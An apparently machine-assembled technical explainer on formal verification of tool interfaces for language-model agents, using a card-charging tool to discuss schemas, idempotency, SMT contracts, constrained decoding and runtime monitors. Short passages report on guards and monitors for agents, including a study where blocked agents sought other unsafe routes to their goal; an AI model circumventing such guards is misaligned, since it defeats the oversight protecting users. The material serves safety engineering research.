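# Formal verification of tool interfaces for language-model agents: matching definitions, idempotent calls and replay

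## How an agent calls a tool and what it means to verify it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are calls to tools, which might search a mailbox, write a file or charge a credit card. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a program meets an exact statement of what it should do, for every input or every run, not just those tested. It is hard to apply to a whole agent, because nobody has an exact statement of what a language model should do. It suits tools much better, because a tool is ordinary code behind a narrow interface, and engineers can prove or mechanically check a fair amount about that interface.

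The two properties that matter most are tool-definition alignment and idempotent replayability. Tool-definition alignment means that a tool's definition, the text the model receives about it, matches what the tool's code does. Idempotent replayability means that a call, or a whole run, can be repeated without repeating its effects. Neither term has a settled meaning in the literature, so both need to be explained from simpler ideas, starting with a single call.

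### One call, start to finish

Take a tool named `create_charge`, which charges a customer's saved card. It accepts a customer, an amount, a currency and, optionally, an idempotency key: an identifier that lets the tool recognise a repeat of a charge it has already made. All the model sees of the tool is a definition like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "create_charge",
  "description": "Charge a customer's saved card. Amount is in the currency's smallest unit.",
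  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["usd", "eur", "jpy"] },
      "idempotency_key": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The input schema is written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted structure of data. The model's input never includes the handler, the code that runs when a call arrives.

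The common interface for passing such definitions is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each revision is named for its date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a move to two releases a year, and the protocol's roadmap lists the next for March 30, 2027.

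A call goes through these steps, which follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The host, the application that runs the model, sends a `tools/list` request to a server. The server returns its tool definitions.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context along with the user's request, say, to charge Ana 50 dollars for the May invoice.
3. The model emits a tool name and arguments: `create_charge`, with Ana's customer number, 5000 and `usd`. Nothing has happened to Ana's card yet.
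4. The host, ideally after showing the user what is about to happen, sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request.
5. The handler runs. It contacts the payment processor and records the charge.
6. A result comes back, usually as text ("Charged 50.00 USD"), and the host adds it to the context. The model carries on from there.

The model chooses its action based on one piece of text and receives the outcome in another, with no access to what happens in between.

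Errors come in two kinds. A protocol error means the request was bad, for example because it named an unknown tool or was malformed. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result with an error flag set, and its text should help the model fix the arguments and try again. The host learns of either error only if a reply reaches it. If the reply is lost, the host cannot tell whether a charge failed or succeeded.

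A server can also respond that it needs more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client (the part of the host that handles the protocol) then sends the call again with that input, and the second request must have a different message number. One intended charge can therefore take two requests even when nothing has gone wrong, and the message numbers can't be used to link them.

The July revision also removed sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep state between calls now issues an explicit handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This helps verification because more of the relevant state appears in the arguments. However, any copy of the server can receive any request, so a handler that stores used idempotency keys in only one copy's memory will miss a repeated call sent to another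 copy.

### Annotations

A definition may carry annotations, optional machine-readable hints about how the tool behaves. Apart from a display title there are four, with these meanings in the Python types published as Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may make destructive updates, as opposed to purely additive ones. The default is true.
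- `idempotentHint`: calling the tool repeatedly with the same arguments has no additional effect on its environment. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool may interact with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does and a memory tool does not. The default is true.

The destructive and idempotent hints only mean something for a tool that is not read-only.

The definition of `create_charge` above has no annotations, so a client that follows the defaults will assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Those assumptions are about right, but filling in the hints by hand is harder than it looks. A charge adds a row to a ledger and deletes nothing, which makes it additive, though Ana may consider it destructive. The tool is also safe to repeat only when the caller supplies a key, and a true-or-false hint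 can't express that condition.

Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a server can mark a tool read-only and delete your files anyway. They distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and they want the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce any guarantee that has to be true. Another option is to verify that the hint is true of the code, but the client still needs some reason to believe that the server is running the verified code.

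### Contracts, invariants, safety and liveness

In verification, "contract" has a more exact meaning than in the maintainers' post. It is a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the tool must then satisfy. For `create_charge`, the precondition might be that the customer exists, has a saved card and owes a positive amount in a supported currency. The postcondition might be that the ledger holds exactly one new charge for that amount and that the reply includes its identifier. If the caller breaks the precondition, the contract does not specify what happens next, although any sensible handler refuses the call.

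An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. The most important invariant for the running example is that no intended charge appears in the ledger twice.

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) uses a small demonstration to show that an invariant can hold while the contract the agent sees varies. A fictitious bank has a `transfer_funds` tool and a rule that transfers above 10,000 dollars need a compliance code. One version of the tool states the rule only in its prose description, and the other puts it in the input schema, where a validator can check it. Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code. The ledger refused the transfer in both cases, so the invariant held. The prose version returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The schema version named the missing field, and the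 agent copied the code from its prompt, tried again and succeeded. Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call, so the demonstration isolates the effect of where the rule is stated but doesn't measure how often models forget the code.

Properties of whole runs divide into safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The second charge for the May invoice is such a point, because a refund would not change the fact that Ana was charged twice. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request to charge a card eventually gets an answer. No finite stretch of a run can break it, because the answer might still come.

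Specifiers often write both in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every point from now on") and F ("at some point from now on") to ordinary logic:

- Safety: G(charges for this operation ≤ 1)
- Liveness: G(request ⇒ F answer)

The literature on agents uses these terms more loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses "safety property" for any temporal formula that an agent's finite plan has to satisfy. One of its examples, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), forbids data access whenever the agent is not authenticated, and is also a safety property in the strict sense.

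The distinction matters in practice because a tool that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. A `create_charge` that refuses every request will never charge anyone twice. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents on transactional tasks in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The agents looked for other ways to reach the goal, and those were also unsafe.

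### What each method delivers

A type checker reads source code without running it and confirms that each operation receives the kind of value it expects. For `create_charge`, it can establish that `amount` is an integer wherever the handler uses it, including on paths that no test has run. The check is automatic and takes little effort. But 5000 cents and 5000 dollars are both integers, so the checker will accept a handler that confuses them unless the programmer has given the two separate types. In Python and TypeScript, both common languages for MCP servers, programmers can also exempt code from checking. And because the arguments come from outside the program, the types describe them reliably only after they have been validated.

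An SMT solver checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints. Suppose the handler rejects charges above 1,000,000 cents. The schema above sets no maximum, so an engineer can use the solver to find an amount that the schema allows and the handler rejects, perhaps 1,000,001. If the engineer adds the maximum to the schema and runs the solver again, it will prove that no such amount exists among all the integers. The solver may also fail to reach a result, because some constraints are too hard for it or belong to a class that no procedure can always decide.

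To use a model checker, the engineer first writes a simplified, finite model of the system, made up of its possible states and the steps between them. The checker then explores every reachable state. For `create_charge`, a state needs only a few facts, such as how many charges the ledger holds and whether a request or a reply is in transit. If the model lets the network lose a message and the host resend the request, and leaves out the idempotency key, the checker will find a run in which the request is sent, the card is charged, the reply is lost, the request is sent again and the card is charged again. A concrete failing run like this is the most useful thing a model checker produces. To check a temporal formula, the checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the formula, then searches for a run that the automaton and the model share. The number of states limits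 how large a system can be checked. Dantas and colleagues say current verified agent systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, because the number of states grows exponentially with plan length.

With proof assistants such as Lean and Coq, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. The theorem can cover any number of customers and retries, whereas a model checker would usually need a bound. Dafny, a language in which programmers write contracts next to the code, offers some of the same strength with less manual work by passing most of the proof to an SMT solver. The main objection to these methods has traditionally been the labour they require, but language models are reducing it. One system in the survey, DafnyPro, reached 86% proof success on a benchmark of Dafny programs.

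Finally, a runtime monitor compares each call with a rule during a run and blocks the call if necessary. It doesn't need to predict what the language model will do next. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, and in one study of household agents it cut unsafe actions by about 65%. A monitor checks only the current run, up to the present moment. It can catch a second charge but can never establish that an answer will fail to come, so engineers usually replace "eventually" with a deadline such as "within 30 seconds", which is a safety property that a monitor can check.

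Every method proves something about a model of the code, under stated assumptions. A proof that `create_charge` never charges twice will assume, among other things, that the database completes a write entirely or not at all, that the compiler translates the handler faithfully, and that the payment processor honours the key it receives. Another party runs the processor, and if it deletes keys after a day, a later retry can charge Ana twice even though the theorem is still true. Monitors avoid some of these assumptions because they check real events, but they cover only the events that pass through them.

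People can also prove the wrong statement. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language. About 96% of the translations were grammatical, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. These figures come from one benchmark of older models, so the rate has probably improved. Even so, a sound checker applied to a mistaken formula gives false assurance, and nothing in its output shows the mistake.

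### Where `create_charge` can go wrong

Informally, alignment means that what the model reads about a tool is true of the code behind it. In `create_charge`, the inputs can be misaligned if the description gives amounts in the smallest currency unit, here cents, but the handler reads them as whole dollars. Ana then pays 5,000 dollars for a 50-dollar invoice, even though every message satisfies the schema. The function can be misaligned if the handler only places a hold on the card and another program has to collect the money. The handler may also email Ana a receipt that the definition doesn't mention. One unexpected receipt is harmless, but an agent that makes forty test charges would send her forty.

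Replayability means that somebody can restart an agent after a crash, or run it again from a chosen point, and no charge, email or file write happens a second time. The running example offers several ways to lose it:

- The reply goes missing, and the host sends the call again without a key.
- The host crashes after the handler has charged the card but before saving the result. On restart the model forms the call afresh and makes up a new key, so the handler takes it for a new charge.
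- The handler tries to be clever and treats any two calls with equal arguments as one. Ana buys the same thing twice in an afternoon, and the shop gets paid once.

The two properties can also fail together. Suppose the handler processes keys correctly, but its definition describes `idempotency_key` as "a reference for your records". A model given this description has good reason to use a new reference for each attempt. The handler then treats each attempt as a separate payment, as its programmer intended, and Ana pays twice.

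## What schemas and types can guarantee about a call

Several of the failures above begin with a bad argument, and the input schema is the part of a tool definition that software can check arguments against. How useful that check is depends on what the schema can express and whether the handler matches it.

### Validation

A JSON Schema validator checks whether a JSON value satisfies a schema. For `create_charge`, it checks that the arguments form an object, that the customer, amount and currency are present, that the amount is an integer of at least 1, and that the currency is one of three codes. Validation decides whether a value belongs to ⟦S⟧, the set of all values that a schema S admits. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Validation failures go back to the model as tool execution errors.

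Most JSON Schema keywords constrain values of one type and ignore all others. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) defines this behavior formally. For example, `minimum: 1` means "if the value is a number, it is at least 1". If the `create_charge` schema omitted `"type": "integer"`, the string "fifty" would pass.

An object schema also allows properties that it doesn't define, unless its author forbids them. The `create_charge` schema doesn't forbid them. Suppose the model writes `idempotencyKey` instead of `idempotency_key`. The validator accepts the call, because the misspelled property counts as a permitted extra and the correct one is optional. A handler that looks only for the correct name then finds no key, and a retry charges Ana again. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema turns the misspelling into an error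 that the model can fix.

The July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) lets input schemas use every keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the current version of the language. Schema authors can now write conditional rules with `if` and `then`, as in the bank transfer that needs a compliance code only above 10,000 dollars. For `create_charge`, they could set a different maximum for each currency. Richer schemas can be slow to check, and they can refer to schemas elsewhere on the web, so Caldeira advises implementers to limit schema depth and validation time and never to fetch external references automatically.

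If a correct validator runs before the handler, every set of arguments that reaches the handler belongs to ⟦S⟧. Validation does not show whether Ana exists, she owes the money or the handler will accept the amount.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is generating text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and choosing one. Before each choice, a constrained decoder rules out the tokens that cannot lead to valid output. After `"amount":` it blocks a quotation mark, because the schema calls for an integer. After `"currency": "` it allows only tokens that can begin `usd`, `eur` or `jpy`.

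The guarantee applies only to completed output and to the rules the decoder has compiled. Some decoders support only part of JSON Schema, and a reply that hits a length limit may stop partway through an object. A server can't determine how a client produced a call, so it still has to validate the call.

Constrained decoding can greatly improve how reliably small models follow a schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, with free decoding and with two constrained decoders. With free decoding, 79% to 100% of outputs satisfied the schema, depending on the model. With either constrained decoder, all outputs did. Some content also improved. Two models had written receipt prices as strings, such as "$4.98", and their accuracy on that task rose from zero to 100% when the decoder forced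 a number. XGrammar, one of the constrained decoders, took only 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and slowed generation by a few percent at most.

Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model only searched, under every decoder. Its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model made both calls and got full marks from the scorer, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

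Whether constrained decoding makes calls more correct depends mostly on how often the model gets the format wrong without it:

- *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 99 requests, each with a schema and one correct answer. Decoding under the schema gave more exact matches than decoding under the general grammar of JSON, which in turn beat free decoding.
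- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's calls with expected ones. For Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed calls, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.
- *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of calls that satisfy the schema and still fail on the same benchmark. In one, the model left out an optional argument that it could have inferred. The `idempotency_key` of `create_charge` is optional as well, so a decoder won't force the model to supply it.

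A badly chosen constraint can also remove the right answer. If the decoder must produce one of ten tool names, the model cannot decline when none of the tools fits. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines this problem. The schema for choosing a tool needs an explicit "none" option.

### Schema-handler agreement as set inclusion

A schema can be perfectly enforced and still disagree with the handler. Let H be the set of arguments that pass the handler's own input checks. The schema S agrees with the handler when

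⟦S⟧ ⊆ H

that is, when the handler accepts every argument that the published schema admits. H has to leave out anything that depends on stored data, such as whether the customer exists. No fixed schema can track a changing customer table, and conditions of that kind belong among a tool's preconditions.

The reverse inclusion, H ⊆ ⟦S⟧, means that the schema allows every call the handler would accept. Breaking it is usually less serious, since the agent just can't make some calls that would have worked. Sometimes the schema is deliberately stricter than the handler, for example when a company wants to let agents make only small charges through a handler that its accountants also use.

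If an engineer can write the handler's checks as a second schema T, a program can decide the question. The type definitions or API specification behind the handler often contain most of T already. The program builds a schema that admits exactly the counterexamples, the values that satisfy S and don't satisfy T:

```text
allOf: [ S, not T ]
```

If nothing satisfies this combined schema, then ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦T⟧. If something does, the program can return it.

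An inclusion check can find the missing maximum from the SMT solver example, where the `create_charge` handler rejects amounts above 1,000,000 cents. T is then the same as S with `"maximum": 1000000` added to the amount. A value breaks T if it is not an object, lacks a required property, has a property of the wrong type, names an unsupported currency, or has an amount below 1 or above 1,000,000. Each of these contradicts S except the last. An inclusion checker therefore searches among amounts above the limit and could return:

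```json
{ "customer": "", "amount": 1000001, "currency": "usd" }
```

Adding the maximum to the published schema may not be enough. If the handler also rejects unknown properties, the next counterexample might be an otherwise valid one-cent charge with a stray `memo` field. The handler surely rejects the empty customer name in the example above, but neither schema sets a minimum length, so the checker won't report it. The proof covers only T, so if T leaves out one of the handler's checks, the result can be wrong about the real code.

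### The cost of deciding inclusion

*Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) addressed the same subset question for schemas in general. Deciding whether one schema is included in another is EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. Checking a single value against a schema takes only polynomial time for the classical drafts of JSON Schema.

The difficulty comes from the negation. Suppose a handler accepts ten alternative forms of argument, each with five constraints. A counterexample has to break at least one constraint in every form, and there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, ways to choose one constraint from each.

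Older tools dealt with this in two ways. Rule-based checkers compare the two schemas piece by piece, which is fast, but they can fail to prove an inclusion that holds. One still found 38 real bugs in a machine-learning framework. Witness generators expand the combined schema and look for a value that satisfies it. They can settle every case in principle but often run out of time.

Baazizi and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method they call refutational normalization. Their program expands the negated schema one piece at a time and stops when it reaches a contradiction. It first makes the quicker comparison, checking whether one of the handler's alternative forms covers the published schema by itself, and runs the complete search only if none does. They compared the three kinds of checker with a limit of ten minutes per test. The main collection held 1,056 comparisons between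 successive versions of real schemas, and three others held comparisons larger than 25 kilobytes.

| Checker | Solved, version comparisons | Median time when solved | Solved, large comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 84% | 52 ms | 6–13% |
| Witness generation | 87% | 198 ms | 11–50% |
| Refutational normalization | 99.7% | 4 ms | 88–93% |

The rule-based tool supports only an old draft of JSON Schema, and it failed mostly by crashing or giving no answer, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the rule-based approach. Even the new checker solved only 66% of schemas with five or more branches in certain combining keywords. It supports the classical drafts except for `uniqueItems`, and newer schemas must be translated first. These limits should not matter for a schema as small as that of `create_charge`, and the hard part for a typical tool is getting an accurate T.

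### A valid call with the wrong meaning

Even when the inclusion holds, an argument can have one meaning in the schema and another in the handler. If the schema defines an amount in cents but the handler treats it as dollars, the handler will accept a valid amount of 5000 for Ana's 50-dollar invoice and charge her 5,000 dollars.

No inclusion check can detect a mismatch in units. If two handlers accept the same set of arguments H, but one charges in cents and the other in dollars, the check gives the same result for both. Telling them apart requires a postcondition or a test that compares what they do with the number.

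The model can also make the mistake, sending 50 for the 50-dollar invoice and collecting 50 cents. Yen are a worse case because the currency's smallest unit is the yen itself. A model that multiplies by 100, as it would for dollars, will charge 500,000 yen for a 5,000-yen bill, which is still under the maximum.

Renaming the property `amount_in_smallest_unit` would probably help, since the unit would appear each time the model fills in the field. But the unit would still be expressed in a name that people and models have to interpret. The protocol's own documentation has a similar gap. Its example weather tool declares the temperature as a number and mentions Celsius only in the description, so a Fahrenheit reading would pass validation. Separate types for cents and dollars help only inside the handler, because some code has to label the incoming 5000 as one or the other, and the type checker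 doesn't verify that the label is correct.

### Agents with prose, schemas and diagnostics

Schemas might also help because models read them more accurately than prose. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) ran a controlled test of this. They wrote one contract for each tool and generated both a prose description and a JSON Schema from it, so that the two carried the same information. An agent then worked with the prose, the schema, or the schema plus structured error messages that identified the faulty field.

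The eight tasks involved diagnosing software faults from logs, metrics, configuration files and a small code repository. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to finish. Sigdel and Baral did 288 runs, using three random seeds, and excluded 12 because the model timed out.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid but unhelpful calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
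| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut invalid calls by about a third, while the diagnostics had no effect. The agent used the steps it saved to make calls that were well formed but unhelpful. The rise in unhelpful calls is partly due to how they were counted, because only valid calls could be classed as unhelpful.

The study is weak evidence about current agents. Sigdel and Baral tested one model with half a billion parameters, which solved no tasks under any condition, so the study can't show whether better interfaces help agents finish more tasks. They also used deterministic decoding, so the three seeds may provide less evidence than three independent runs would. The design is the useful part, especially the care they took to give every interface the same information, and somebody should repeat it with a capable model.

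### Error messages as part of the interface

The model also reads a tool's error messages, but a schema can specify little about them beyond their being strings. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and had coding agents label them. Of these, 949 included a next step for the caller. About half of those steps depended on something the server cannot observe, such as whether the caller has a terminal. In messages about credentials, 62 of the 67 steps were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page.

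Xu and Wu then tested how such advice affects agents that can only call tools. They replayed benchmark tasks up to a certain call, made that call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. The experiment covered 168 scenarios, seven types of failure and five OpenAI models, with 15,120 trials in the main test.

When a login had expired, the wording mattered a great deal. The agent had a login tool and had used the credentials earlier in the conversation, so it could always repair the fault itself. The average recovery rates were:

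- 82% when the message gave only the cause
- 45% when it added a terminal command
- 84% when it named the server's login tool instead

The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the test, fell from 75% with the cause alone to 6% with the terminal command. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user. For developers who can't change a third-party server, Xu and Wu tried having a small model delete the advice before the agent read it, which brought average recovery back to 82%.

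Rate limits produced an even larger difference. Agents recovered 6% of the time after "Wait before retrying." and 88% of the time when the message named the call to repeat. They recovered 59% of the time after a bare "Operation failed." but only 5% after an accurate statement of the cause, because agents that learned of a rate limit mostly stopped. In the test, the repeated call succeeded at once, and repeating it was safe because the first attempt had never reached the service. A server that advises repeating a payment whose outcome is unknown could cause a second charge.

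The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit. Recovery stayed within four points of the rate for "Operation failed.", presumably because the agent could see the mistake in its call. This fits the null result for diagnostics in Sigdel and Baral's pilot. Caldeira's demonstration is an apparent exception, because the agent recovered only when the error named the missing field. However, the code around that agent attempted repairs only after errors about invalid parameters, so the opaque message never led to a second try.

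All five models come from one company, and a coding agent with a terminal could simply have run the command. Still, if one of the server's own tools can fix the problem, the error message should include that tool's name, which is easy to do.

### Types for a whole agent

Schemas describe one call at a time. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, applies types to the way an agent's parts fit together. The lambda calculus is a minimal formal language in which every program is built from functions, and a typed version assigns each function an input type and an output type. Liu's version has terms for a model call, a tool call, a choice between branches, memory, a checked condition called a guard, and a loop with a maximum number of steps. The rule for chaining two components is typical:

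If e₁ : A → B and e₂ : B → C, then (e₁ followed by e₂) : A → C.

The type system rules out agents that pass one component's output to another that expects a different type, leave out a branch of a choice, or change the type of a memory entry partway through a run. Liu proves that a well-typed agent either produces a result of the declared type or stops at a failed guard. A loop limited to n steps always ends if each model call and tool call ends.

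Liu checked the core theory in the proof assistant Coq, with 1,519 lines containing 42 theorems and no steps left unproved. The proofs treat models and tools as functions that always return a result, although real ones can time out. They also cover only deterministic model output.

In the published argument for the bound on loops, Liu assumes that the body of a loop calls the loop again at most once per step, but the typing rule shown for loops doesn't enforce this. A body that calls the loop twice is well typed, and with a limit of 20 it can run 2²⁰ − 1 times, over a million. The loop still ends, but the limit on steps and the cost estimate based on it no longer hold. When a loop reaches its limit, it returns whatever it has, which has the right type whether or not the agent has finished the job.

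For tool calls, the larger limitation is that model inputs and outputs are all plain strings. A correct request to charge Ana 50 dollars has the same type as a request to charge her 5,000, or as any unrelated text, so a schema is still needed to check the arguments.

Liu also built a configuration checker from the calculus and ran it on 835 public agent configurations from GitHub. The checker reported at least one error in 786 (94.1%). The errors it reported most often were a missing tool for ending the loop (483 cases) and a missing system prompt, the standing instructions to the model (282 cases).

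That headline figure is due more to where developers put things than to broken agents, because many frameworks supply the missing pieces in Python code, which the checker did not read. When Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand, only 27 were real, a precision of 54%. A version that also analysed the Python code reached 96% on those 50 and 100% on a larger sample of 175. For the most common framework in the larger sample, though, Liu relied on general knowledge of how the framework works and did not inspect each file. Revising the rule for missing loop endings to account for how each framework stops its agents cut the 483 reported cases to 88 configurations with no visible way to stop.

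## Checking preconditions, postconditions and the order of calls

A validator can confirm that `create_charge` received an integer amount, but not that Ana still owes the money. Conditions like that belong in the tool's contract. Other rules, such as getting the user's confirmation before a charge, concern more than one call. Engineers can write both kinds as logical formulas and have software check them. The methods differ mainly in whether they check the tool before deployment, each call as it happens, or a whole plan before it runs.

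### Proving a contract with an SMT solver

The usual notation for a contract is the Hoare triple, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{P} t {Q}

If the precondition P holds and the tool t runs to completion, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For `create_charge`, Q still requires that the ledger gain exactly one matching charge and that the reply include its identifier. P must also require that the amount not exceed what the customer still owes.

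The triple covers only calls that run to completion, so a handler that charges the card and then crashes before replying doesn't violate it.

To prove a contract, a developer uses an SMT solver to search for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfy the precondition and match what the code does, but break the goal. For example, the contract implies that the customer never pays more than the invoice total. In the query below, `total` is the invoice total and `paid` is what the customer has paid so far, both in cents. The developer's first attempt at the precondition limits a charge to the invoice total.

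```text
(declare-const total Int)
(declare-const paid Int)
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const paid_after Int)

; precondition
(assert (and (<= 0 paid) (<= paid total)))
(assert (and (<= 1 amount) (<= amount total)))

; what the handler does
(assert (= paid_after (+ paid amount)))

; negated goal
(assert (not (<= paid_after total)))

(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `sat` (satisfiable), which means that some values meet all the constraints. It can also print such values, for example a total of 1, 1 already paid, an amount of 1 and 2 paid afterwards. These values describe a one-cent invoice that the customer has already paid and now pays again. The same thing can happen with Ana's May invoice for 5000 cents. Here `sat` indicates a fault, and the developer can use the printed values directly in a test.

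The precondition should have limited the charge to what the customer still owes. With `(<= amount (- total paid))` in place of `(<= amount total)`, the solver returns `unsat`, which means no integers meet all the constraints. The amount is at most total − paid, so paid + amount is at most total, which contradicts the negated goal. The result covers every invoice and amount. The solver can also return `unknown`, in which case the goal is neither proved nor disproved.

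If the developer mistypes the precondition so that no values can satisfy it, the solver returns `unsat` for any goal, and the result proves nothing about the handler. Running the query again without the negated goal catches this mistake, because the solver should then return `sat`. The query also reduces the handler to one equation, which leaves out simultaneous calls. If two calls both read `paid` as 0 before either writes, Ana can pay too much even though the proof is correct.

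### Checking each call as it happens

A host can also check contracts while the agent runs, without proving anything about the handler. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of trusted facts and gives every tool a Hoare-style contract. When the model asks for a tool, the system finds candidates, drops any whose precondition the record doesn't satisfy, and runs the best remaining one. It then checks the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, the system adds it to the record. Otherwise it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next candidate.

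In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but its contract also requires a humidity reading, so ToolGate discards the answer and calls a second tool. This only adds one extra call for a weather lookup, but the same procedure is dangerous for a payment because ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool has run. A failed check keeps the bad result out of the agent's record but doesn't undo the charge. If `create_charge` charged Ana's card and returned a reply without an identifier, ToolGate would record no charge and might move on to a second payment tool.

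Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a benchmark with over 16,000 web APIs, and on three parts of MCP-Universe, whose tasks use real MCP servers. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of the MCP-Universe tasks, against 51.5% for the best competing method. The three parts have 45, 33 and 40 tasks, so this lead is about two or three tasks in each. Success fell to 52.5% without precondition checks, 46.2% without postcondition checks and 37.6% without either.

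On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, 17.6% for failing preconditions and 11.8% for failing postconditions. Nearly half of the precondition failures involved invented values, such as the identifier of a file that didn't exist. The most common postcondition failure was an empty result that the API had reported as a success. These figures are good evidence that contracts help agents finish tasks, but they don't measure how much harm the contracts prevented.

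Many of the rules an agent must follow come from a company's written policy rather than from any one tool. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated an airline's policy into SMT constraints so that a solver could check planned calls against them. The policy comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, whose airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 1,242 words of rules. Before the solver checks a call, a language model extracts from the conversation the values that the constraints need, such as when the customer booked.

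Here the solver's answers have the opposite meaning. The query contains the policy, the known facts and the statement that the policy permits this call, with no negated goal, so `sat` lets the call through and `unsat` blocks it. If a call is blocked, the agent receives a minimal set of conflicting constraints as an explanation and can replan up to three times.

With the query in this form, missing facts make the call more likely to be allowed. If a rule requires the user's confirmation and the query doesn't include whether the user confirmed, the solver can set that value to true. Each tool therefore has a list of values that the language model must extract, and the check depends on that list being complete. A stricter design would negate the permission and allow the call only on `unsat`, which means that the policy permits the call whatever the missing values are.

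With the checker, the share of the agent's write calls (those that change data) that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct write calls, and its overall success rate barely changed, but it became more consistent. When the test required success in four repeated trials rather than one, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and 40% without it. The invalid calls that remained probably came from wrongly extracted values, rules missing from the constraints, and calls that the policy allows but the task didn't need.

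### When the formula differs from the written rule

The main objection to these methods is that they check a formula, while the actual obligation is written in English. Winston and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly. When they asked a language model for the constraints directly, it produced code with syntax errors. A repair loop fixed the syntax, but the resulting code had only 50 to 60 lines and omitted many essential rules. An automated-reasoning tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines, and a language-model judge estimated that these covered 95% of the policy.

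One of the rules in that longer version allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking. The tool encoded it as an implication:

booked within 24 hours ⇒ cancellation allowed

Suppose a customer booked three days ago. The left side is false, so the implication holds whether or not the right side does. The solver can set "cancellation allowed" to true, answer `sat` and let the cancellation through. A human reader understands that the English rule also forbids later cancellations, but the formula has to state this explicitly:

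cancellation allowed ⇔ (booked within 24 hours, or another listed exception applies)

No proof based on the first formula can reveal the mistake, because the proof uses that formula as its standard of correctness. Winston and colleagues found such errors by running the benchmark, and they fixed the loose constraints by hand. That is a sensible way to debug a formula, but they tuned the constraints on the same benchmark they used for the evaluation.

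Some shifts in meaning between a requirement and its specification are harder to notice. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) design rules for a calendar agent. Their written requirement is that the agent promptly notifies all other attendees whenever it changes an event. Their specification requires one email to every attendee directly after each update. An email that leaves out the new time satisfies the specification but not the requirement. They checked their design with Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser explores every run up to a set length, and it found no violations once the rules were in force. But the analyser was checking the specifications, so it could not detect an uninformative email.

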